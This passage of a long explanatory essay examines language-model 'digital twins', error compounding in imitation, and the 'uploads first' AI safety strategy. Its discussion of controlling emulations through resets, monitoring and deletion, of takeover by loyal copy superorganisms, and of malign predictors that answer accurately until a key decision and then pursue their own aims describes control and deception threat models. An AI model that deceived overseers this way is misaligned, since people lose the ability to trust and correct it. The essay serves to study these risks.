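| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
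| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using the full records instead of only the demographic facts improved accuracy by just 0.002, which could easily be chance. It improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results overall, and twins based on Centaur did worse.

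Peng's team describes five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- Their answers varied less than people's did, for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. A twin with full records gave answers closer to those of a twin with only demographic facts than to the person's own.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
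- They leaned towards certain opinions. For example, they trusted other people more than the participants did, and were more willing to let algorithms make hiring decisions.
- They were too rational and knew too much.

An exception to the last point is people's tendency to keep whatever option is preselected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the famous one in training. This suggests that some of the twins' apparent humanity comes from reading about such experiments.

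Richer records reduce some of these distortions. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, adding interviews and survey answers roughly halved seven of eight measured distortions, but excessive rationality in the money games didn't improve. Experimental effects were also still typically about five times as large in the twins as in people.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on material that is closer to Anna's letters than a survey is. The researchers gave models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality test as the writer would. Having the posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more posts didn't reliably help. The models did best with people whose personalities were near the middle of the range. They often did badly with people at the extremes, or did well at one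 end and badly at the other. The study used old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones might answer more accurately from the same posts.

### Why averages can look accurate

Suppose half the people in a group answer 3 to a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half answer 5. A program that predicts 4 for everyone is always off by one point. The scale has a range of six points, so the program's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, although it has no information about any individual. A second program, also without information about individuals, predicts 3 for a random half of the people and 5 for the rest. It matches the group's average and spread exactly, but half its predictions are off by two points, so its accuracy is also 0.83.

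Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, looked for this problem in four public datasets, including the one from Peng's studies. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher than the language model in all four datasets. Finding that average requires asking many people each new question, which a twin is supposed to make unnecessary. But the result shows that a twin can get a high accuracy score without capturing much about the individual.

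The twins' predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in people's deviations. That small share was real information about individuals, since in the Peng data it fell from 4.4 per cent to almost nothing when the researchers matched each person with someone else's twin.

Most of what the twins missed was something lasting about the person rather than inconsistency in their answers. Ahn and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and found that about 61 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable. Nearly all of this stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, Anna might be warier than most people of long journeys and more relaxed than most about money, and a general description of her character would reveal neither. The twins recovered about a tenth of these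 question-specific differences, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

The records contained some information that the language model did not capture. A simple statistical model, fitted to other people's records and their answers to each question, explained two to three times as much of the variation in answers as the language model did. It still left most of the variation unexplained, so the records probably also lacked much of the information needed.

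In one of Ahn's datasets, the twins captured far more of people's individual views on government policies than of their answers to other questions. A person's politics is a good predictor of which policies she will support. The General Social Survey includes many policy questions, which helps to explain why Park's twins did relatively well.

Researchers also calculate correlations in different ways. Peng's team calculated them across people for each question. Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, so a twin scored higher if it agreed with statements that nearly everyone agrees with. In the 2026 revision, twins given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits. Yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the group average for everyone.

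In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment but revealed little about which people differed from it. That might be enough for a market researcher, but a copy of Anna has to reproduce how she differs from other people.

### How small errors compound

All these tests consist mostly of separate questions, so one wrong answer doesn't affect the next. If a twin took over Anna's correspondence, its mistakes would affect the letters it had to answer later. If it replied too warmly to the wedding invitation, her cousin would write back more warmly than he had ever written to Anna, and her letters would contain no example of how she answered a letter like that.

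An imitator's own mistakes can cause distribution shift by putting it in situations that its training examples rarely cover. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much damage this can do. A program that learns to steer by watching a good driver sees few examples of a car half off the road. If a small mistake puts it there, it has little to imitate and may make a worse mistake.

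Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the original would have got into. In the worst case, every step after the first error goes wrong too. An error at step *t* of *T* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up ε times this cost for every step gives ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *T*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound as

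*J*(imitator) ≤ *J*(original) + *T*²ε

where *J* is the expected total cost and no single step costs more than 1. If ε is 0.001, the added cost is at most 10 over 100 steps and at most 40 over 200. Over 1,000 steps the formula gives 1,000, which is no guarantee at all, since there are only 1,000 steps to get wrong.

Errors can grow this way in the machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose a copy uses its own last answer as its state and makes a slip once in 1,000 steps. If a tester supplies the correct previous answer every time, the copy gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. Without the tester, its answers are wrong from the first slip until a second one corrects the error, and it gets about 284 of the first 1,000 answers wrong on average.

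If the chance of a slip at each step is ε, the chance of making no slips in T steps is (1 − ε)ᵀ. At ε = 0.001, this is about 37 per cent for 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 steps. If Anna makes 100 small decisions a day, her twin would face 10,000 of them in 100 days.

### Noticing and correcting slips

These calculations are pessimistic because most mistakes in life can be corrected, as when a driver who drifts towards the verge steers back. Ross and colleagues show that if each slip adds at most *u* to the total penalty before recovery, the added penalty is at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the imitator itself gets into. With *u* = 3, that is 3 over 1,000 steps instead of a possible 1,000. To keep ε low, they let the imitator act, ask the original what she would have done in each situation it reached, and train on her answers. Anna could do this by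 correcting letters that her twin had drafted, but only while she was alive and willing.

Later theory is more encouraging about learning from records alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds that an imitator trained with the same kind of loss as a language model can avoid the quadratic growth. Its result for an original who always acts the same way in the same situation assumes that some setting of the imitator matches her exactly. Anna's choices vary, and for originals like her the paper shows that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. A language model is also unlikely to have a setting that matches her exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when no setting matches the original exactly, better training methods can reduce the build-up of errors, but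 practical methods can do so only up to a limit.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a long addition task. They gave each model a list that assigned numbers to many short words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best open model in this test had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models' accuracy also fell as they went on, whereas people usually improve with practice. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. A twin could drift in the same way, because one out-of-character reply makes another more likely.

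Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps with at least a 50% chance of making no mistakes, which means about one mistake in 3,000 steps. Another approach is to check every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disc puzzle in over a million steps without an error. The system generated several answers for each step and accepted one once it had enough votes. If three independent answers are each wrong one time in 1,000, a majority of them is wrong only about three times in a million.

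So errors need not accumulate when a task has right answers. A twin's drift away from Anna is much harder to correct, because the model cannot check what she would have done. Voting could even make the drift worse, because a twin's mistakes tend towards what is typical and sensible, so the votes would favour the typical reply. If Anna would have given an unusual reply, the system would discard it as an error.

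### Memory, learning and a body

Park's interviews took place in the summer of 2024. A participant may since have married, changed jobs or lost her faith, but the twin built from her interview still answers as she would have that summer. An emulation would also diverge from its original from the day of the scan, but it would keep changing as a person does if its makers had included the rules by which synapses change.

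Developers can give a model a lasting memory by storing notes outside the network and adding them to the text it reads. *Generative Agents* (2023) did this for characters in a simulated town. A program kept a written record of each character's experiences, and the researchers interviewed the characters about their past and their plans. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that such memories got worse over long simulations and that the characters could become more alike. Both used early models, and more capable ones may handle long records better. Notes would let Anna's twin remember the quarrel if somebody wrote it down. But the twin can use a note only when the program adds it to the text the model reads, while Anna's resentment can affect how she reads a letter even when she isn't thinking of the quarrel.

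Notes can also stand in for some of what a person learns from day to day, such as a colleague's name or a better way to do a task. Developers can retrain the network too, but this doesn't always bring it closer to the individual. Ahn and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning on people's earlier answers. In the Peng data, fine-tuning raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the spread in people's real answers. Yet both fine-tuned models captured less of what was particular to each person. Park and colleagues had more success in 2026, when they trained a small open model on their participants' interviews and surveys. It predicted personality about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the same records, though its training had included that task.

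A model trained on records has no direct substitute for hunger, tiredness or pain. A developer could write a program that keeps a number for tiredness, raises it through the day and prompts the model to write as a tired person would, but the model would not need rest. An emulation could include these drives only if its makers also simulated enough of the body and its hormones. These drives probably account for some of the 39 per cent of people's deviations that changed within about four weeks in Ahn's data. A twin can vary its answers just as much by drawing its words at random, but poor sleep won't cause that variation as it can in a person.

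## The "uploads first" strategy and its premises

Supporters of "uploads first" wanted to copy a person's motives, because they hoped that a mind with a decent person's motives could be trusted with abilities no person has had. A digital twin built from records leaves out most of what drives the person it copies.

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman examined the strategy around 2010 at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on their joint work, Salamon called uploads a relatively known quantity compared with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities. She thought emulation probably gave the world better chances, but was unsure whether anyone could make it come first. Nick Bostrom discussed the same choice in *Superintelligence* (2014),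 stressing that brain research could produce brain-inspired AI before uploads, and that even if uploads came first, AI designed from scratch would still follow.

Interest revived once language models made AGI seem closer. In May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford to ask whether emulation could be sped up enough to matter (Foresight Institute, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023). David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a crash programme there that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it later that year with Anders Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and their host in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*. A long memo in 2026 concluded that emulation probably couldn't help with the arrival of AGI.

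The argument for the strategy needs four premises:

1. An emulation keeps the motives of the person it copies.
2. Well-chosen people, or a society of them, can be trusted with the power that emulation would give them.
3. Emulation can arrive before dangerous AI.
4. Emulations would then make the later development of AI safer.

If all four premises are true, it would be good for emulation to come first. It doesn't follow that anyone should try to bring this about, because a failed attempt could leave the world worse off than no attempt.

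### Would an emulation keep its original's motives?

Premise 1 is true by definition for a perfect copy. Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to get software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", meaning that its aims fit human values. But the first emulations won't be perfect. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected a cruder technology to come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

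Motives may be easier to distort than skills. The 2026 memo points out that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, while antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences change how they feel and learn. These influences act partly on the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, which modellers understand much less well than the firing of neurons. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and gradually become a different person, as some people do after years on a drug. A short test would miss this, just as Moravec's patient couldn't detect slow changes by pressing a button.

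Modellers might also fill gaps in their knowledge by training the unknown parts of the emulation until the whole works well. Some critics of emulation research object that this favours whatever works, whether or not a human brain does it that way. In the 2023 dialogue, Thiergart raises a similar worry about a network trained to predict neural activity, which might stop behaving like a human when its inputs differ from its training data. Dalrymple partly agrees. He thinks brain recordings are somewhat better training material than words, but that only a physical scan would let researchers work out what a brain will do without relying on a trained network's predictions.

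Another participant expects that researchers can tell a human mind from a "humanish" one by checking whether the emulation's responses have the same causes as a brain's. He adds that the simplest way to fake a great many human traits may be to have them. This hope is reasonable for traits researchers can test, but loyalty under extreme pressure or restraint with great power would be hard to test in advance.

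An accurate copy may not stay accurate, because someone may edit it. Koene (2011) wanted access to the mind's operations partly so that people could modify "even the reward functions of our minds", while keeping behaviour directed at survival. This possibility appeals to people who want more freedom to shape themselves, but it is a danger for anyone relying on premise 1. Salamon said uploads might make themselves smarter by altering their brains, and warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

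Even without editing, an emulation's values could drift. Salamon imagined a project that is four years ahead of its rivals and runs its uploads at 1,000 times human speed, which would give them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Nobody knows what a person would care about after even 200 years, and the longer the uploads think, the harder it becomes to predict their values from their human origin.

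*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way to stop value drift. The operators save an emulation whose loyalties they have tested thoroughly, run copies of it for a limited time, then delete them and start again from the saved version. Each reset would also erase whatever the copies had learned, so for longer jobs Shulman suggests saving a new version after the emulation has acquired the knowledge it needs. The operators would then have to repeat their tests, because the emulation's values might have changed as it learned. Resetting therefore works well for guards and clerks but poorly for the researchers the strategy needs most, who have to spend decades on a problem.

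### Could anyone be trusted with the power?

Shulman's paper is mainly about what happens when emulations don't mind being deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive.

Shulman's argument starts from the fact that people work far better when fresh than when tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when it finished. He estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the most successful copy and delete the others. An emulation that wanted each of its copies to go on living would refuse such work. In a competitive market, groups of emulations that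 accepted it could outbid the others for computers and would soon make up most of the population. Hanson predicted that competition would favour uploads willing to accept low pay, and Shulman adds that it would favour those willing to die for one another.

Such people may not be rare. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter much like Moravec's matter transmitter. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought he dies. Shulman notes that the question concerned a person's successor, so someone could think the traveller survives without caring about copies that exist alongside him. But he adds that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

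This willingness would be frightening in a war. Suppose one country could destroy another by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism might regard the same loss as routine, because it could replace the lost copies as soon as it had built new computers with captured resources.

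It would also make government much easier. With many copies of one tested emulation, a state could have a police force with an officer for every other resident, all with the same unchanging values. Shulman writes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. Rival states could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The inspectors would regularly be reset to an earlier saved version so that they couldn't take military secrets home.

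For Shulman, premise 2 therefore depends on who is copied first. He thinks superorganisms would increase the risk that a single group with bad values takes over the world, and reduce the risk that endless competition destroys everything people value. He recommends selecting, testing and cultivating the early emulations very carefully. He had presented the idea in January 2010 at an Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The title includes AI because any software worker can be copied.

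Hanson replied in a long blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, which treats the paper as support for a view he had often argued against, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Shulman shows why copies might accept deletion, but accepting deletion isn't enough to make them act as one mind. Two soldiers may both be ready to die for their country and still disagree about whether to attack. Frequent resets would keep copies in agreement, but the copies would lose much of what they could otherwise learn.

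Choosing the right people would also be hard, because the scan would destroy the donor's brain. One reader of the 2023 dialogue predicted that any volunteer would be highly unusual and perhaps a dangerous fanatic. Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers accept great risks for things they care about, and that people who are dying anyway might volunteer. These replies show that a project could find sane volunteers, but it would still have to choose from a small group, and would need people who were both trustworthy and skilled at the research. The uploads would also face decisions nobody has faced before, such as what to do with a million copies of themselves, and the 2026 memo adds that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

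The measures that would make emulations safer would also expose them to abuse. The operators in Shulman's proposal would test copies in staged situations, watch their thoughts directly and delete thousands of them. Salamon compared a system of carefully controlled uploads to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can be watched at any moment, and admitted that moral objections might rule it out. At the 2023 workshop, the philosopher Robert Long treated emulations as an easy case in the debate about AI welfare because they are so similar to people. If he is right, a project that relied on testing and deleting emulations would be mistreating people and giving them a good reason to turn against it.

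The ethical problems would begin with animals, which researchers would emulate before humans. Many early attempts would go wrong. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) says the moral status of these virtual animals is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat them.

Criminals could do worse things to emulations than any research project, because someone who stole an emulation could copy it without limit and do anything to it in private. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think the danger of brain emulation depends largely on computer security. If people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, they argue, open research would make the technology safer, but if deep insecurity is unavoidable, openness could make it more dangerous. They tentatively favour openness. Their argument raises a practical problem for supporters of premise 2, because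 even a trustworthy emulation is unsafe if the computer running it is insecure.

### Could emulation come first?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation might arrive. His program generated 100,000 random scenarios. In each it drew a level of detail at which the brain must be modelled, centred on detailed electrical activity, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Combined with a random projection of computer prices, these gave the year when hardware would be good enough. The program also drew a starting year for serious research within the next three decades, then added about ten years for scanning and a more uncertain period for the neuroscience needed to interpret the scans. The arrival date was the latest of the three:

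*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

He ran the model with two sets of data on past computer performance.

| Result | Main data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware never good enough | 20 per cent of scenarios | 51 per cent |
| Median arrival, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Arrival before 2040, if it arrives | 2.4 per cent | 10 per cent |
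| Hardware arrives last | 56 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Scanning arrives last | 8 per cent | 17 per cent |

Sandberg advises taking the dates "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. He also assumes that emulation is possible in principle. The model's most useful feature is the rule for *T*, under which extra money brings emulation forward only if it speeds up whatever would have come last. Salamon thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that funding could help there. With the main data, faster neuroscience would bring emulation forward in only about a third of the scenarios. In most of the others, researchers would finish sooner and then wait for cheaper computers.

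Experts were divided at the time. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked them which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46 per cent of participants at conferences on AGI included whole-brain emulation, but none of the most cited AI researchers did.

In 2023, Dalrymple proposed using money to beat such forecasts. The proposal relies on expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak preserved tissue in a gel and swell it until an ordinary light microscope can show its fine structure. They would attach fluorescent labels to membrane proteins, which determine how a neuron turns chemical signals into electrical ones. To learn what the labels mean, researchers would grow organoids, tiny clumps of living human neurons, record their activity, and then scan them. A program could learn from the paired recordings and scans how to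 predict activity from a scan.

He argued that most other molecules could be ignored because people react so fast that chemicals have time to cross only the tiny gap at a synapse. He reasoned that everything else involved must be electrical, and electrical signals in tissue depend on membranes. He estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that labelling enough proteins would be a serious obstacle, and 30 per cent that glia, brain cells other than neurons that also influence signalling, would be one.

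Dalrymple estimates that the microscopes needed to image a nervous system in ten years would cost $120 billion. A nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres takes up about 1.9 cubic metres once it has been expanded elevenfold in each direction. One microscope images 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the work would require about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. X-rays from particle accelerators might cut the cost to $3 billion, but they can't distinguish many kinds of protein, so this would work only if the shape of a cell and its synapses revealed which proteins they contain. The winning project at the workshop where Dalrymple spoke was a survey of such imaging methods, and it received $3,000.

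Several readers pointed out a serious gap in the argument from reaction times. It covers only what a person does in a few seconds, while learning takes hours or days and involves slower chemistry. Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form new memories. He also didn't think uploading would save the world even if researchers solved this problem, which was partly why he wasn't pursuing it. Dalrymple, who proposed the best-known crash programme, therefore doubts premise 4, even if his plan could satisfy premise 3.

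Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, answered the dialogue a day later in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He doubts that people can copy a brain without first working out how it functions. In an earlier post, he had argued that building brain-inspired AGI is far easier than understanding the brain. Together, these views undermine premise 3, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to upload it would already know enough to build AI from the same principles.

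AI has meanwhile advanced much faster than emulation. At the 2023 workshop, Thiergart said she had shortened her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Saad (2025) calls progress on emulation modest compared with AI and says that detailed emulations of human brains may be decades away. The 2026 memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while Schons's central estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s. These dates are guesses, but premise 3 now holds only if AI takes longer than many researchers expect and emulation takes less time than its own supporters expect.

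### Could the attempt make things worse?

Salamon named three things an emulation project needs: faster hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience. All three also help people who want to build brain-like AI. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom expected emulation research to spill over into neuromorphic AI even before the research produced a distorted human mind. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person.

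Some critics conclude that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. Their argument runs like this:

1. Some parts of a brain are much easier to emulate than others, so researchers will be able to emulate many parts long before they can emulate a person.
2. Some of these parts will contribute to intelligence, for example by learning efficiently.
3. AI companies are well placed to turn such discoveries into more capable AI.
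4. A collection of useful parts doesn't have a person's values.
5. So progress on emulation makes dangerous AI likelier until the final stages, which a project is unlikely to reach.

These critics accept that a finished emulation would be very valuable. They reject premise 3 because the research produces its dangerous results before the emulation is finished. They also doubt that a project could keep those results secret, since it would need many people for many years, and competitors benefit even from knowing that something can be done.

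Koene and Sandberg considered the objection in a discussion reported in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, and concluded that emulation research might not help AI much. As Hanson had argued, an emulation project can in principle copy the brain's parts without learning what algorithms they carry out. This is plausible for scanning and wiring maps, but less convincing for the rules by which synapses change. An emulation needs those rules to be able to learn, and they may be what an AI company would most want.

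The harm a leak could do depends on how much AI developers still need from neuroscience. Even the critics say that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This rough estimate fits the history of language models, whose developers made rapid progress by using more text and computing power. If they continue to do so, emulation research is unlikely to do much harm, and for the same reason it is unlikely to produce an upload in time. The danger is greater if current methods stall and AI companies have to look to the brain for new ideas, but emulation would also have its best chance of coming first in that case.

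### The second transition

Salamon said that if emulation came first, the situation would not be stable, because people able to design AGI could do so faster as uploads. The uploads would have to develop AGI safely or somehow stop all such research permanently. This is Bostrom's second transition, in which the world, having survived the arrival of emulations, would also have to survive that of designed AI.

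Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first. If emulation comes first, let *r*₁ be the risk during the arrival of emulations and *r*₂ the risk from AI afterwards, provided the world has survived that far. Then "uploads first" is safer only if

*r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂ < *r*₀

If *r*₀ is 20 per cent and *r*₁ is 10 per cent, *r*₂ has to be below about 11 per cent. The emulations would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half just to offset the risk from their own arrival. If *r*₁ is 20 per cent or more, no reduction would be enough. These numbers are invented, but the inequality shows that premise 4 requires a large benefit.

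Salamon gave several reasons to expect one. A leading project could use its head start for safety work instead of racing. Uploads would run faster whenever computers did, so the AI programs they were studying wouldn't seem to speed up. Uploads might also take a longer view than humans because they could expect to live much longer, and copies of one person might find it easier to cooperate.

Most of these advantages depend on speed, and according to the 2026 memo, early emulations probably would not be fast. The memo estimates that each would need about 20,000 specialised AI chips, costing roughly $40,000 an hour, and could run at most about five times as fast as a human. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would provide 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. An hour of an emulated expert's work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a living expert. At the 2023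 workshop, the researcher Jacob Cannell similarly said that emulation must cost no more than AGI to compete.

Sandberg's model suggests why high costs might be normal. If hardware is the last technology to be ready, a million dollars buys at most one emulation. People would have plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would come first, but there would be few uploads to work on AI safety. If neuroscience is last, computers will already be cheap, and a breakthrough could be followed by thousands or even billions of emulations. They could do a great deal of research, but they could also transform the economy and the balance of power before anyone had prepared, which would raise *r*₁. The scenarios that best support premise 4 are therefore among the most dangerous at the start.

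Dalrymple's memoryless uploads would be even less useful. Readers of the dialogue argued about whether an upload of a gifted student, scanned just before a mathematics olympiad, could solve the problems without changing any synapses. The host guessed that it could. A sceptic replied that the student's real achievement was the months of learning beforehand, and that an emulated physicist who couldn't learn might know a lot of string theory but would never add to it. Making AI safe is an unsolved problem, so it probably needs people who can still learn.

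They also disagreed about whether more time would be enough. One reader thought a community of safety researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years, if a solution exists. Another expected them to choose a plausible but wrong answer and "kill everyone at the end of the hundred years". More time helps only if researchers can recognise their mistakes before acting on them.

AI could also come first. Salamon mentioned that a partly controlled AI might help people build emulations, which would then supervise the development of more advanced AI. This plan doesn't need premise 3, but somebody would have to stop AI from advancing in the meantime. The 2026 memo estimates that even with AGI's help, a first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because technicians would still have to grow cells, scan tissue and test the method on a mouse. It concludes that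 emulation could matter mainly if governments agreed to halt AI development for that long.

The memo then asks how much earlier funding would help in such a pause. Suppose the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulations take *T* months to build. Finishing a short time Δ earlier matters only if the pause would have collapsed in that interval, which has a probability of about

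*h*Δe^(−*hT*)

The gain in the chance of finishing in time is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). The memo's guess is that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of twelve, which would raise that chance by less than one percentage point even in the most favourable case. A longer pause would help the strategy far more than faster brain research, but it would also give biological researchers more time to make AI safe without uploads.

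## Whether the case for trusting uploads extends to language models

Even an upload that nobody can build in time might be useful as a definition. Suppose developers want a powerful AI to pursue whatever goal a thoughtful person would choose after centuries of reflection. They have to specify that person exactly, but they don't have to run a simulation of her. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested doing this with recordings of one brain instead of a complete scan in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He doubted that this was an adequate way to control AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

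The proposal works roughly like this:

1. Researchers record what goes into a person's brain and what comes out.
2. They define the person as the simplest program that turns those inputs into those outputs.
3. They describe an imaginary setting in which the program has an enormously powerful computer and all the time it needs.
4. They tell the AI to pursue whatever goal the program would eventually settle on.

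*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which takes one line to write down but is very hard to calculate. The AI would have to estimate the program's answer, perhaps by asking living people.

A 2012 reply, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objects that Christiano leaves the hard part, working out what people value, to simulated humans. He does, but supporters of uploads do the same on purpose, because they trust people to do it better than any formula written in advance. Choosing what to simulate is a more serious problem. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that hunger makes people less charitable, yet our capacity to suffer from it seems to be part of what makes us sympathise with others. Whoever decides whether the program gets hungry will therefore influence the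 values it ends up with.

### When the best-fitting program isn't the person

Christiano's definition only requires the program to fit the recordings, so it replaces emulation with imitation. Whether the program is still the person depends on which other programs also fit. In the usual formal version, the Solomonoff prior, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ). If two programs both fit and one is 20 bits shorter, the shorter one gets about a million times the weight.

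*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four programs that would all predict what someone types next:

- a simulation of the person and her immediate surroundings
- a simulation of the whole Earth, from which the program picks out her typing
- a simulation of the whole universe from the beginning of time, from which it picks out her typing
- a simulation of a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours

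The weight ignores how long a program takes to run, so a huge simulation can receive more weight than a small one. A universe with simple laws and a simple beginning might take fewer bits to describe than a brain with its accidental details, although the program would need extra bits to find the person. Such a program is dangerous because the universe's inhabitants may have aims of their own. If they guess that someone is relying on the prediction, they can predict accurately until an important decision and then give whatever answer suits them. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a scenario in which they run many simulations of important decision makers and interfere right after the decisions. Christiano (2011) had discussed such problems in *Hazards for formal specifications* before he published the proposal.

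No real network can contain a universe, so this scenario is remote from language models. But the underlying problem is ordinary. Several programs can match every recording and later behave differently, as the lookup table and the two-state machine do. A scan of the brain would rule out many of the wrong programs by showing how the right one is built.

Even if a program always predicted Anna correctly, we couldn't infer from it what she wants. Suppose she declines the wedding invitation and is miserable all summer. She may have wanted to avoid her cousin and succeeded, or wanted a reconciliation and chosen badly. Any record of choices fits many combinations of aim and competence, including the absurd one in which Anna wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always picks the worst way to get it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule this out, because reversing both the aim and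 the competence takes hardly any extra code.

A faithful copy avoids this problem as long as nobody tries to improve it, because it acts on whatever motives Anna has without anyone needing to identify them. Developers who want to keep her motives but add abilities she lacks have to distinguish her motives from her abilities.

### Building on imitators

Christiano's later schemes used networks trained to imitate people. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such scheme, iterated amplification, for tasks too complicated for a person to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to several copies of a weak model. A new model learns to produce the combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of the new model on harder questions, and the process repeats. The paper reports success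 on small algorithmic problems.

If each round preserved the person's good intentions, the result might be trustworthy and far more capable than she is. But each model learns from a team that includes its predecessor, so a flaw in one model can pass to the next.

Christiano's *Against mimicry* explains the appeal of the simplest scheme, a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such an AI would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. But real machines can't copy people exactly, and the closest available copy may be a bad one. Suppose a person stacking blocks succeeds in three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. By several natural measures of imitation, the robot copies her better if it always knocks the blocks over, which matches her 5 per cent of the time,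 than if it always stacks them slowly, which she never does.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that researchers training a system by imitation will tend to do tasks in ways it can copy. In the example, the person could stack the blocks slowly. Adapting to the system is harder with language models because most of the text they learn from was written without a network's abilities in mind. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* treats imitation as most suitable for very powerful systems, which can do it well, but notes that practical systems are likely to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others.

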